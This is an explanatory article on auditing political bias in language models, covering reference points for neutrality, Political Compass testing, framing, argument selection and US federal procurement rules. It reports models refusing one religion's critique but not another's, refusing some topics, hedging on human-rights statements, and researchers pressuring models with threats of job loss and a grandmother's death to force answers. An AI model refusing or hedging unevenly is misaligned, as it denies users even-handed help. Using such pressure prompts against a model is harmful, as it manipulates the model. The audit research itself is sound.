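# Measuring political bias in large language models: compass tests, framing, argumentation and legal reasoning

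## What political bias in a language model is and where it can appear

Political bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model treats political sides, judged against a stated reference point. To count as systematic, the difference must appear across many questions or many repetitions of one question, so a single odd answer shared on social media is not enough. The reference point may be the views of the median voter, equal treatment of two sides, or the correct conclusion from a rule. People disagree about which reference point is right, and an answer that looks fair by one can look slanted by another.

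### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. At each step, the program uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could follow, picks one and adds it to the text. The user's message is the prompt, and the answer is the continuation.

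Sampling means picking the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token; at one, it uses the model's own probabilities. Chatbots normally use some randomness, so the same question brings different wording each time and sometimes different content. A single answer is therefore not enough to identify a political lean. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. For this Princeton study, 160 people put election questions to ChatGPT just before the US midterms of November 2026, and each person sent every question several times to account for the variation.

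Developers build a model in two main stages. First they train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that Dolma, a public training collection of three trillion tokens, takes 85.3% of its data from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. Barolo points out that patterns common in the training text become common in the output. There is no obvious reason why political arguments should be an exception. This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with suitable responses, until it answers a question instead of extending it.

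Base models and instruction-tuned models need different prompts, which affects how they can be tested. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which presents two collections of machine-written English and Czech, gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a text to continue. Instruction-tuned models needed an explicit request for a long continuation. A questionnaire that works on a chatbot may get no usable reply from its base model.

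Most people use language models through commercial chatbots, which add standing instructions from the company, tools such as web search, and often a memory of earlier conversations. Auditors typically test models without these additions, sending their questions through an API, an interface for other programs. The Algorithms+Elections Project warns that the chatbot and the API model can differ substantially, so API findings are weak evidence about what a ChatGPT user sees.

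### Five places where a lean can appear

Political bias is easiest to spot in a text's stance, meaning whether it is for, against or neutral on an issue. Questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which turns answers to 62 statements into a point on a chart, measure little besides stance. ChatGPT rarely takes an open stance on a current election. In the Princeton audit, model judges (language models that score another model's answers) found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 replies to questions about whom to vote for. A strong stance is also not enough to show bias. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who hates cats but dislikes all animals equally, and so has no bias against cats in particular.

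A model can also refuse to answer. Some refusals follow company policy and apply to everyone alike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when a Los Angeles voter photographed her ballot in 2026 and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whom to vote for, it at first declined to say. Refusals become a form of political bias when they are uneven. Phan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, and it listed ten kinds of harm, from the cover-up of abuse to political authoritarianism. When they made the matching request about Islam, it refused to attack any religion wholesale but offered to discuss particular doctrines and practices. Either reply could be defended on its own, so the difference is visible only when the two are compared.

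Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to include and stress, and which words to use. Word order alone can change the framing. Phan and colleagues give the example of saying that a speech was well received but contained controversial claims. Saying instead that it contained controversial claims but was well received makes the speaker look better without changing any facts.

Political bias can also appear in which arguments a response includes and how much weight it gives them, though this is not always separable from framing. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, use "argument salience" for the emphasis a text gives each argument through inclusion, space, order and commitment, meaning whether the text asserts the argument or raises it only to rebut it. They put 28 contested questions to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Moonshot's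 newer Kimi K3, and compared the answers with a list of arguments for and against. Even when given a thousand words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average. All eight models therefore selected among the arguments, and their selections leaned towards the economic left and towards personal liberty on social questions.

Finally, political bias can appear when a model applies a rule to a case. Suppose the law forbids employers to pay anyone less than the minimum wage, and two campaign offices, one for each major party, have underpaid their interns in otherwise identical circumstances. A model that finds a breach in one office but excuses the other shows political bias, even if it has expressed no opinion on wages or parties. The standard for judging bias is clearer here than elsewhere because the rule and the facts determine the correct answer.

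Companies divide political bias into different categories. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores five behaviors: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and declining political questions without good reason. These cover stance, refusal, framing and the balance of arguments, but not how a model applies rules to cases. OpenAI found that political refusals were rare in GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5. This is compatible with the later GPT-5.5 result on religion, because OpenAI's grader scored answers one at a time, and uneven refusals are hard to detect without comparing answers about both sides.

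### One question, two answers

Take an invented case. Somebody asks a chatbot whether the minimum wage should rise, and one model produces this:

> There are arguments on each side. A higher minimum wage raises the pay of people who clean, cook and care for a living, many of whom cannot cover rent on what they earn now. It also reduces staff turnover, which saves employers money. Some business groups claim that it could lead to job losses.

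Another model produces this:

> There are arguments on each side. A higher minimum wage prices out anyone whose work brings in less than the new rate, and young and unskilled workers are usually the first to lose their jobs. It also makes food more expensive for the poorest families. Some campaign groups claim that it could reduce poverty.

Neither answer refuses or recommends anything, so a reader labelling stance would probably have to mark both as neutral. But the first answer has 37 words on reasons for a rise and 9 on a reason against, and the second exactly reverses that proportion. Each puts its favoured side first and states it as plain fact, then attributes the other side to an interested party who "claims" that something "could" happen. The framing also differs, with one answer presenting the wage as what a cook lives on and the other as a price that shuts people out of work.

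A single slanted answer does not show that a model is biased, since the next sample might lean the other way. If forty out of fifty samples lean the same way as the first, the pattern needs explaining. Phan and colleagues call such bias covert because each choice of words can be defended on its own, and the pattern appears only across many answers.

### Left, right and a second axis

The terms "left" and "right" come from the seating of the French National Assembly in 1789. Today the left generally favours more redistribution, and the right favours more reliance on markets and tradition. A person who wants both low taxes and legal drugs is hard to place on a single left-right line, so many researchers use two axes. The economic axis runs from left (a larger role for the state in the economy) to right (freer markets). The social axis runs from libertarian (personal freedom first) to authoritarian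 (order and authority first). Views on the minimum wage fall on the economic axis, and views on the death penalty fall on the social axis.

Some political topics fit neither the social nor the economic axis. Of the 28 topics that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used, 19 bore on the social axis and 9 on the economic, with two counted under both, and two further topics fitted neither. With such an uneven split, a set of questions can provide much more evidence about one axis than the other.

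Where a view falls on these scales depends on the country. "Liberal" means left of centre in the United States and often means pro-market in Europe. Tax-funded health care for everyone is a demand of the American left, while in Britain the Conservative Party supports it too, so a model that praises it is taking a side in the United States but repeating a consensus in Britain. One way to account for this is to score models alongside real parties, as Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) do in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They use the two-dimensional space of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. OpenAI drew its topics from US party platforms and American cultural disputes, and began with US English. It reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but this does not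 establish where the political centre lies in each. Compass positions can also change with the language of the test, as Chatterjee (2026) found for eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in *Navigating the digital spectrum*.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Measuring political bias in language models has practical value because many people now get information from them. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily.

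The share of people who use chatbots for political information depends heavily on the question asked. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed between 12 and 18 October 2026, or some 20 million people nationally, said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll of registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from a chatbot. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites the highest figure, 40% of adults, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. That figure is consistent with Verasight's April survey, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), in which 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so at most 44% sometimes do.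 Much of the spread seems to come from wording, because following one election through a chatbot is a narrower habit than ever having asked it something political.

People who ask chatbots about elections seek facts more often than voting advice. Of the 8% of U.S. adults who Pew found use chatbots for election information, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked a claim, and 40% had sought suggestions on how to choose a candidate, according to the local news site FingerLakes1.com in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That last group is about 3% of all U.S. adults. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) report a similar pattern in actual queries to Grok and ChatGPT, analysed by Jonathan Nagler of New York University. Between 5 and 18% of the queries were political, and far more of those sought facts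 than judgements. An audit made up only of "which side is right?" questions would therefore miss most political queries.

People can also encounter a language model's political bias without deliberately asking it a question. Six in ten US adults read the AI summaries above search results, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and these readers include people who would say they never ask a chatbot about politics.

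By contrast, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. It attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask slanted political questions. The figure is a percentage of all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it is a poor guide to the share of political answers that are biased. Even at that rate, a billion responses could contain up to 100,000 biased ones.

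### The order of an audit

An audit goes through roughly the same steps whichever of the five places it examines.

1. Choose the reference point, and do it before collecting any answers. An auditor who picks the standard afterwards can pick the verdict with it.
2. Fix what is under test: the model version, the route to it (API or consumer product), the language, the temperature and the date. Results age quickly. OpenAI's own bias scores fell by about 30% between its earlier models and GPT-5.
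3. Write the prompts and collect several answers to each. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan ran 28 topics at six answer lengths on eight models, five times over, which makes 6,720 requests. Seventy-five went unanswered, because Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused questions about prostitution or sex selection.
4. Score the answers, with human readers or a model judge. OpenAI used a version of GPT-5 as its grader, including for answers that GPT-5 had written.
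5. Check the scoring against people. For each of their three labelling tasks, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan had two annotators go over 200 items, and their model judge agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.
6. Combine the results without letting one measure hide another. Phan and colleagues score the evenness of a model's rhetoric separately from its helpfulness, because a model that hedges on every political question would look perfectly balanced on the first measure while being of little use to anyone.

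## Deciding what an unbiased answer would be

An audit starts with the choice of a reference point, and researchers use at least six.

### Six reference points

The simplest standard for an unbiased answer is the centre of a questionnaire's scale, so that a model scoring away from zero counts as biased. But whoever wrote the questions also chose where zero falls, and Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, note that researchers who give models these tests do not argue that zero is neutral. A test that forces a choice also rules out a balanced answer. The instruction-tuned model in *The Neutral Mask* (2026) presented several perspectives on all 84 prompts when it could write freely, so a left-leaning questionnaire score may partly reflect the format.

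In a democracy, the median voter's position has a better claim to be the unbiased answer, because it comes from what citizens think. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale on which 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican, and the median US voter is near 0.30. That point changes from year to year and from country to country, and a majority can be wrong about a fact. A model could also match the median voter on average while being far to the left on health care and far to the right on policing.

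Checking whether a model treats two sides equally doesn't require defining a midpoint between them. GPT-5.5's replies about Christianity and Islam failed this test. But a model could pass it by flattering every politician or by refusing everybody. Equal treatment can also give a weak position more credit than it deserves. American broadcasters faced this complaint under the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 rule that required them to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that many people believe stations responded by avoiding controversy.

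A fourth standard is the range of reasonable views. Wikipedia's neutrality policy roughly follows this standard, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) adapts the policy into instructions for model judges. Under these instructions, a neutral article presents all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, without exaggerating fringe ones. An article that gives two sides the same number of words could therefore break the rule, since coverage should be proportional rather than equal. It is difficult to decide which viewpoints are significant. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule: if an answer has room for *k* positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population (a quarter, for four positions) is sure of representation. This rule can still let in views that a society has decided to exclude. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025)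 raises the objection that giving every opinion an equal chance could violate constitutions or human rights.

The obvious standard for a factual question is accuracy, or expert consensus where the auditor cannot check the facts directly. This standard is much less useful for political questions that have no factual answer. Evidence can show how much a carbon tax would cut emissions, but not whether the cut is worth higher fuel bills.

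Finally, an auditor can ask readers from opposing sides whether they approve of an answer. Stray and colleagues use this approach to define neutrality formally. Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be two opposing groups' approval of an answer *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the frontier condition, an answer that both groups disliked equally would count as neutral.

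They tried this on 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 from the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from the conservative side. When they told it to write a short paragraph for each side, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68. The frontier condition also mattered in practice, because Grok 4.1's ordinary answers had a gap of only 0.01 but reached the frontier on just one of the 20 issues.

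Approval is also a flawed standard, because readers can approve of a falsehood and some object to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservative approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer than for one written from the conservative side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". An auditor who uses this standard has to accept that some readers consider an answer fair only if it agrees with them.

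### Measuring position instead of bias

Aldahoul and colleagues (revised 2026) would rather drop the word "bias". In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. Political bias would then be a deviation from neutrality, but they argue that neutrality has no clear definition, so political bias cannot have one either. They propose measuring expressed ideology, which is the pattern of positions a model takes, placed on the same scale as those of voters, legislators or judges.

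This is an improvement in one respect, because it does not depend on a view about where the model ought to be. Anyone can check the claim that "this model's answers on climate fall to the left of the average strong Democrat's", including someone who thinks strong Democrats are right about climate.

Measuring ideology usefully separates describing a model's position from judging whether it is biased, but that judgment still requires a comparison group. In the same study, most models look moderate beside Supreme Court justices and strikingly liberal beside voters. A researcher can report both results, but a company deciding whether to retrain a model has to choose which group matters and how much distance from it is too much.

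### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no system can achieve it. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Moderate views are political too, so taking the middle position is not neutral. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. They add that training data and human feedback carry people's biases, and that a model with no lean on average can still produce a slanted answer by chance.

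Together, these arguments make a strong case that no answer is neutral by every standard, but they do not rule out an answer that meets one stated standard. The point about moderates is a good objection to using the centre of a scale, but equal treatment of two sides does not depend on a centre. The point about silence counts against refusing to answer. Hidden intentions matter little to an auditor who scores text, and repeated sampling accounts for chance variation.

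Fisher and colleagues want developers to keep pursuing neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | The model offers a related fact instead of an answer | The chosen fact can look like an endorsement |
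| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers grow long, and weak views gain credibility |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The label does not remove the slant |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and matching topics alike | Answers ignore personal needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | Users hear their own views back |
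| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings can still sway users |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory answers |

These eight approximations of neutrality do not approximate the same thing. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as *M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*), meaning that a model's answers to request *x* stay about the same whether it has user details *K* or *L*. Reflective neutrality requires the answers to change with the user's politics. A chatbot that tells a conservative and a liberal the same thing about gun control meets only the first definition, so someone must choose between them.

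Fisher and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3, all of which newer models have since overtaken, and decided in advance which kind of response each type of question called for. For political opinions they wanted several views, and GPT-4o gave them 99.3% of the time. For statements drawn from the UN Declaration of Human Rights they wanted a direct answer, so they counted it against Claude that it presented several views on 68.8% of these. This choice depends on a judgement about which views are reasonable, even if many people would agree that the right not to be enslaved needs no opposing view, and Fisher and colleagues call their desired responses subjective.

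### When the facts favour one side

Accuracy and balance conflict when one party's supporters reject something true. The answer that human activity is warming the climate will please one side more, but softening it to even out the approval would make it less accurate.

An older experiment suggested that the conflict might arise even when the training data isn't political. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. The left-leaning statements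 scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The results by topic don't fit well with the explanation that the truth leans left. Among the models trained on truthfulness, the largest tilt to the left was on labour unions, more than three times the tilt on climate change, although answers to science questions can't settle whether unions deserve support. On the death penalty and taxation, the same models preferred right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues found that writing style mostly did not explain the lean, so its cause remains open. The base models they used had at most 6.9 billion parameters, which is small, so the experiment is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

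*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) cites this result and makes the bolder argument that models must lean left if developers train them to be honest and harmless. Honesty requires correcting false claims about climate or vaccines, which Hagendorff says are more common on the far right. Harmlessness requires avoiding harm and exclusion, which the paper treats as progressive priorities. Hagendorff concludes that calling the lean a defect amounts to arguing against safety training.

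The argument from honesty is right that an auditor should not mark a model down for being correct, but it covers only claims that evidence can settle. The argument from harmlessness depends on which values the developer includes, and Hagendorff concedes that current training guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and tradition. If developers could have included them and chose not to, the resulting lean is a design decision rather than inevitable. The GPT-5.4 result also suggests that the lean is avoidable, since an instruction to give each side a paragraph nearly closed the approval gap without retraining.

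Stray and colleagues handle the conflict by separating questions that need an accurate answer, such as "Is climate change occurring?", from questions that need a balanced one, such as "Do you favor carbon taxes?" They tested only the second kind. The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart, because people also disagree about which sources to trust. The researchers expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push a neutral answer towards the facts, but they have not yet tested this.

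### What US federal buyers require

The US government has written rules about unbiased models without settling on a reference point. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, but doesn't apply to what companies sell to the public. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual requests truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

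The order requires accuracy and forbids favouritism, and the only dogma it names comes from the left. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing, for instance, the standing instructions they give the model. A vendor that breaks the contract and does not fix the problem must pay for removing the model.

Detailed instructions followed in December 2025, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for:

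- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also request the vendor's bias tests and their methods. The memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test, but it sets no passing score. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its buyers in a letter that May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

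The order still binds agencies, but their contracts differ in wording. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, adopted a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government can also run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content".

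Nobody has defined that last phrase. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying it could mean very different things to different people. The foundation had already joined a coalition that urged GSA to remove its "ill-defined" requirements, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that is also a member. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that it called compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October and supplied template contract terms that each branch can adapt.

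### One climate answer, four verdicts

Vendors who test their own models can therefore choose their own reference point, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the case for a carbon tax and gets this invented reply:

> Burning fossil fuels is the main cause of recent warming, and the people who burn them do not pay for the damage. A carbon tax makes them pay. It leaves each firm free to find the cheapest way to cut emissions, so it usually costs less than detailed regulation. If the government returns the money in equal payments, no household ends up worse off.

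Suppose also that coders rate the reply 0 on the scale used by Aldahoul and colleagues, where 0 is the position of the average strong Democrat, and that the chatbot argues against the tax at equal length and with equal confidence when asked. For the readers' verdict, the table uses the average approval that Stray and colleagues found for answers written from the liberal side.

| Reference point | What the auditor compares | Verdict |
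|---|---|---|
| Median voter | The reply at 0, the median voter near 0.30 | Leans left by 0.30 |
| Equal treatment | The reply and its counterpart against the tax | No bias |
| Factual accuracy | Each claim and the evidence for it | One false claim |
| Readers on both sides | Approval of 0.75 from liberals and 0.47 from conservatives | Leans left by 0.28 |

The last sentence is the false claim, because a household that burns much more fuel than average would pay more in tax than it got back. An auditor who checked only for equal treatment would miss this error, especially if the case against the tax also contained one.

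If the question were instead "Should the United States tax carbon?" and the reply stayed the same, the factual error would remain, but the reply would no longer pass the equal-treatment test, because it presents only one side when the user didn't ask for one. Bias in this sense depends on both the request and the reply, so scoring replies without their prompts is a mistake.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives each type of prompt its own standard, drawn from interviews with senior experts. A model that argues one side's case on request counts as neutral, and one that refuses fails. Questions about values call for a balanced presentation, and loaded premises should be corrected without overdoing it. Under these standards, equal treatment would be the test of political lean for the carbon-tax request, and accuracy would be a separate check, which the reply would fail.

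## Running a political compass test

The Political Compass Test is a free web questionnaire for people who want to know where they stand politically. It measures a respondent's distance from the centre of its own scale, and its publishers seem to have changed it little since 2001. Researchers gave it to ChatGPT within weeks of the chatbot's release in late 2022, and many have since used it to assign a political position to other language models. Almost every step of the procedure involves a choice that can change the result.

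### From 62 statements to two scores

The test has 62 one-sentence statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, count 18 on personal values, 14 on the economy, 12 on wider society, 7 on the country and the world, 6 on sex and 5 on religion. For each statement, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website returns an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and +10. Negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one.

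An auditor sends the model each statement in a separate request so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The prompt usually contains a question ("What is your opinion on the following proposition?"), the statement, the four options and a forced-choice instruction such as "You have to pick one of the four options". Without that instruction, many chatbots discuss the statement without choosing an option.

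The auditor then assigns each reply to one of the four options. A text search is enough when the model answers with only the label. For longer replies, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to decide which option each one expressed. Rozado checked samples by hand and agreed with GPT-3.5 on 93% of the replies from chat models, but on only 56% of those from base models, whose replies were often incoherent. When a reply fitted no option, Rozado's script repeated the question, up to ten times. This keeps the questionnaire complete, but a model that declines nine times and agrees once is recorded as agreeing.

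An auditor who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need a written reply. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) read off the probability of each of the four answer labels and rescaled them to add up to one. If *p*(*q*, *o*) is the probability of option *o* on statement *q*, and *w*(*q*, *o*) is the number of points that option carries, the expected score on an axis is, apart from a fixed constant,

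*C* = Σ *w*(*q*, *o*) × *p*(*q*, *o*),

summed over all statements and options. A model that puts 55% on "agree" and 45% on "disagree" then scores almost the same as one with the percentages reversed. If the auditor recorded only the likelier option, the two models would look like opposites.

The website does not publish the weights *w*. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, instead submitted each model's answers to the site and collected the scores. Debevc and colleagues estimated the weights by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear formula to the scores. On 50 sets not used in the fitting, the formula was typically off by about 0.003 points, so the weights are now known for practical purposes.

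In this reconstruction, 18 statements affect only the economic score and 43 only the social score. One statement, about stopping "predator multinationals" from creating monopolies, affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. The economic score is noisier because it depends on fewer, more heavily weighted statements. Random answers produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2.0, compared with 1.2 for social scores, so they would land at least two points from the economic centre roughly a third of the time.

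Much less is known about whether the test measures what it is supposed to. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that the test's publishers have documented little about how they developed the statements or tried them out on people. They consider some statements loaded and others irrelevant, such as the one about astrology explaining many things.

### The first results: left and libertarian

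Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte published the earliest of these studies, *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI*, in January 2023, and described ChatGPT as pro-environmental and left-libertarian. They relied mainly on Dutch and German voting advice questionnaires, but also tried five rewritten versions of the compass. According to Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 landed in the left-libertarian quadrant every time, but much closer to the centre when the statements were negated. This was an early sign that wording could affect the result, since a respondent with settled views would switch from agreeing to disagreeing and stay in the same position.

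Later that year, Feng, Park and colleagues reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* that models were spread much more widely across the compass. Rozado notes that many of these models were already dated and were not chatbots. BERT, for example, fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation.

Rozado's study tested 24 chat models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Grok, in December 2023 and January 2024. Rozado gave each model the political compass test ten times. The average score was −3.69 on the economic axis (confidence interval −4.39 to −3.00) and −4.19 on the social axis (−4.84 to −3.54). Most of the ten other questionnaires in the study also placed the models left of centre, though the Nolan Test classed most of the models as centrist.

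These intervals measure how much the 24 models differed from one another, so they don't show how much a single model's score would change if the auditor worded the questions differently. Repeated tests of the same model gave similar scores. But Rozado drew a random opening and closing phrase for every statement, so each completed test averaged over dozens of wordings. That probably made the scores more consistent across repeats than they would have been with one wording per test.

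### Forced and open answers

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that had given the political compass test to language models, and found that 10 had used prompts meant to force a choice. In January 2024 they tested ten models, including two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without forcing a choice. Three of the four GPT versions never chose an option, and the fourth did so once. The highest rate of valid choices, from a version of Mistral 7B, was only 75.8% of the statements.

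Few of the invalid replies were refusals. In a sample of 100 of them, 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side and 6 declined to answer.

The researchers then pressed the models harder to choose an answer, up to telling them that otherwise "I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". GPT-3.5 made a valid choice at least 80.6% of the time under every forcing prompt. GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Forcing therefore produces a compass score only for models that comply, and which models comply depends on the prompt.

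Röttger and colleagues tested whether forced choices matched what the models would write at length by asking GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-4 labelled the results, and its labels matched human labels almost perfectly. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

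About two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on economic statements moved it to the right, and 84.6% of its changes on social statements moved it in the libertarian direction. These shifts don't establish that GPT-3.5 is further right when it writes freely, because it may simply disagree more in essays. In that case, the direction of the shift would depend on how the questionnaire words its statements, and a test with every statement reversed might have shown the opposite shift.

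### Small changes in wording

Changing a single word in the question can affect the answers as much as changing the format. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each statement and kept everything else the same. When they asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Those two points are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the website's chart for the 2020 election. Across the ten versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B to 14.

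People are sensitive to wording too, but rarely to this degree. Some statements got the same answer however the researchers asked, so the models weren't answering at random. Most of the instability came from a subset of the statements, and an auditor who reports only the two final scores hides which ones.

Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a limited set of examples, can also shift its compass score, even when the examples aren't political. They tested four small models before and after fine-tuning, sometimes on political text and sometimes on neutral text. Mistral 7B's economic score moved by 4.3 points after training on summaries of scientific papers, compared with 2.4 points after training on summaries of political news. Across the four models, neutral text shifted scores about as often as political text did. A company that adapts a model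 for customer service therefore can't assume that the original model's compass score still applies. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, though, and larger ones may be harder to shift.

### Replacing the compass with a survey

If the compass statements are part of the problem, an auditor can use better ones from another source. Faulborn and colleagues took items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades to measure attitudes, and compared the results with those from the compass. They tested 11 models, including GPT-3.5, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon, Llama and Mistral.

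Each statement appeared in three forms: the original, a paraphrase and a reversal that expressed the opposite political view. Combining these with ten ways of introducing the statement gave 30 prompts per statement, and running each prompt three times produced 88,110 replies in total. The reversals identify models that agree with any statement. For example, a model that agrees with statements favouring both a strong leader who can ignore parliament and a leader who answers to parliament has no consistent position and should score close to zero.

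Faulborn and colleagues first compute a bias for each side, which is the share of that side's statements the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. Neutral replies count in the total but add to neither share. The overall score is

(Bias_right − Bias_left) / 2,

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, so that its left bias is 0.4. If it also agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right bias is −0.2 and its overall score is −0.3.

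None of the 11 models was clearly on the right. In all three open model families, the instruction-tuned versions were further left than the base versions, which scored near zero with wide margins of error. That fits the idea that the lean comes from instruction tuning, but the base models answered so poorly that it is hard to be sure. One base model, Llama 2 7B, looked moderately left-wing with one introduction and strongly right-wing with another.

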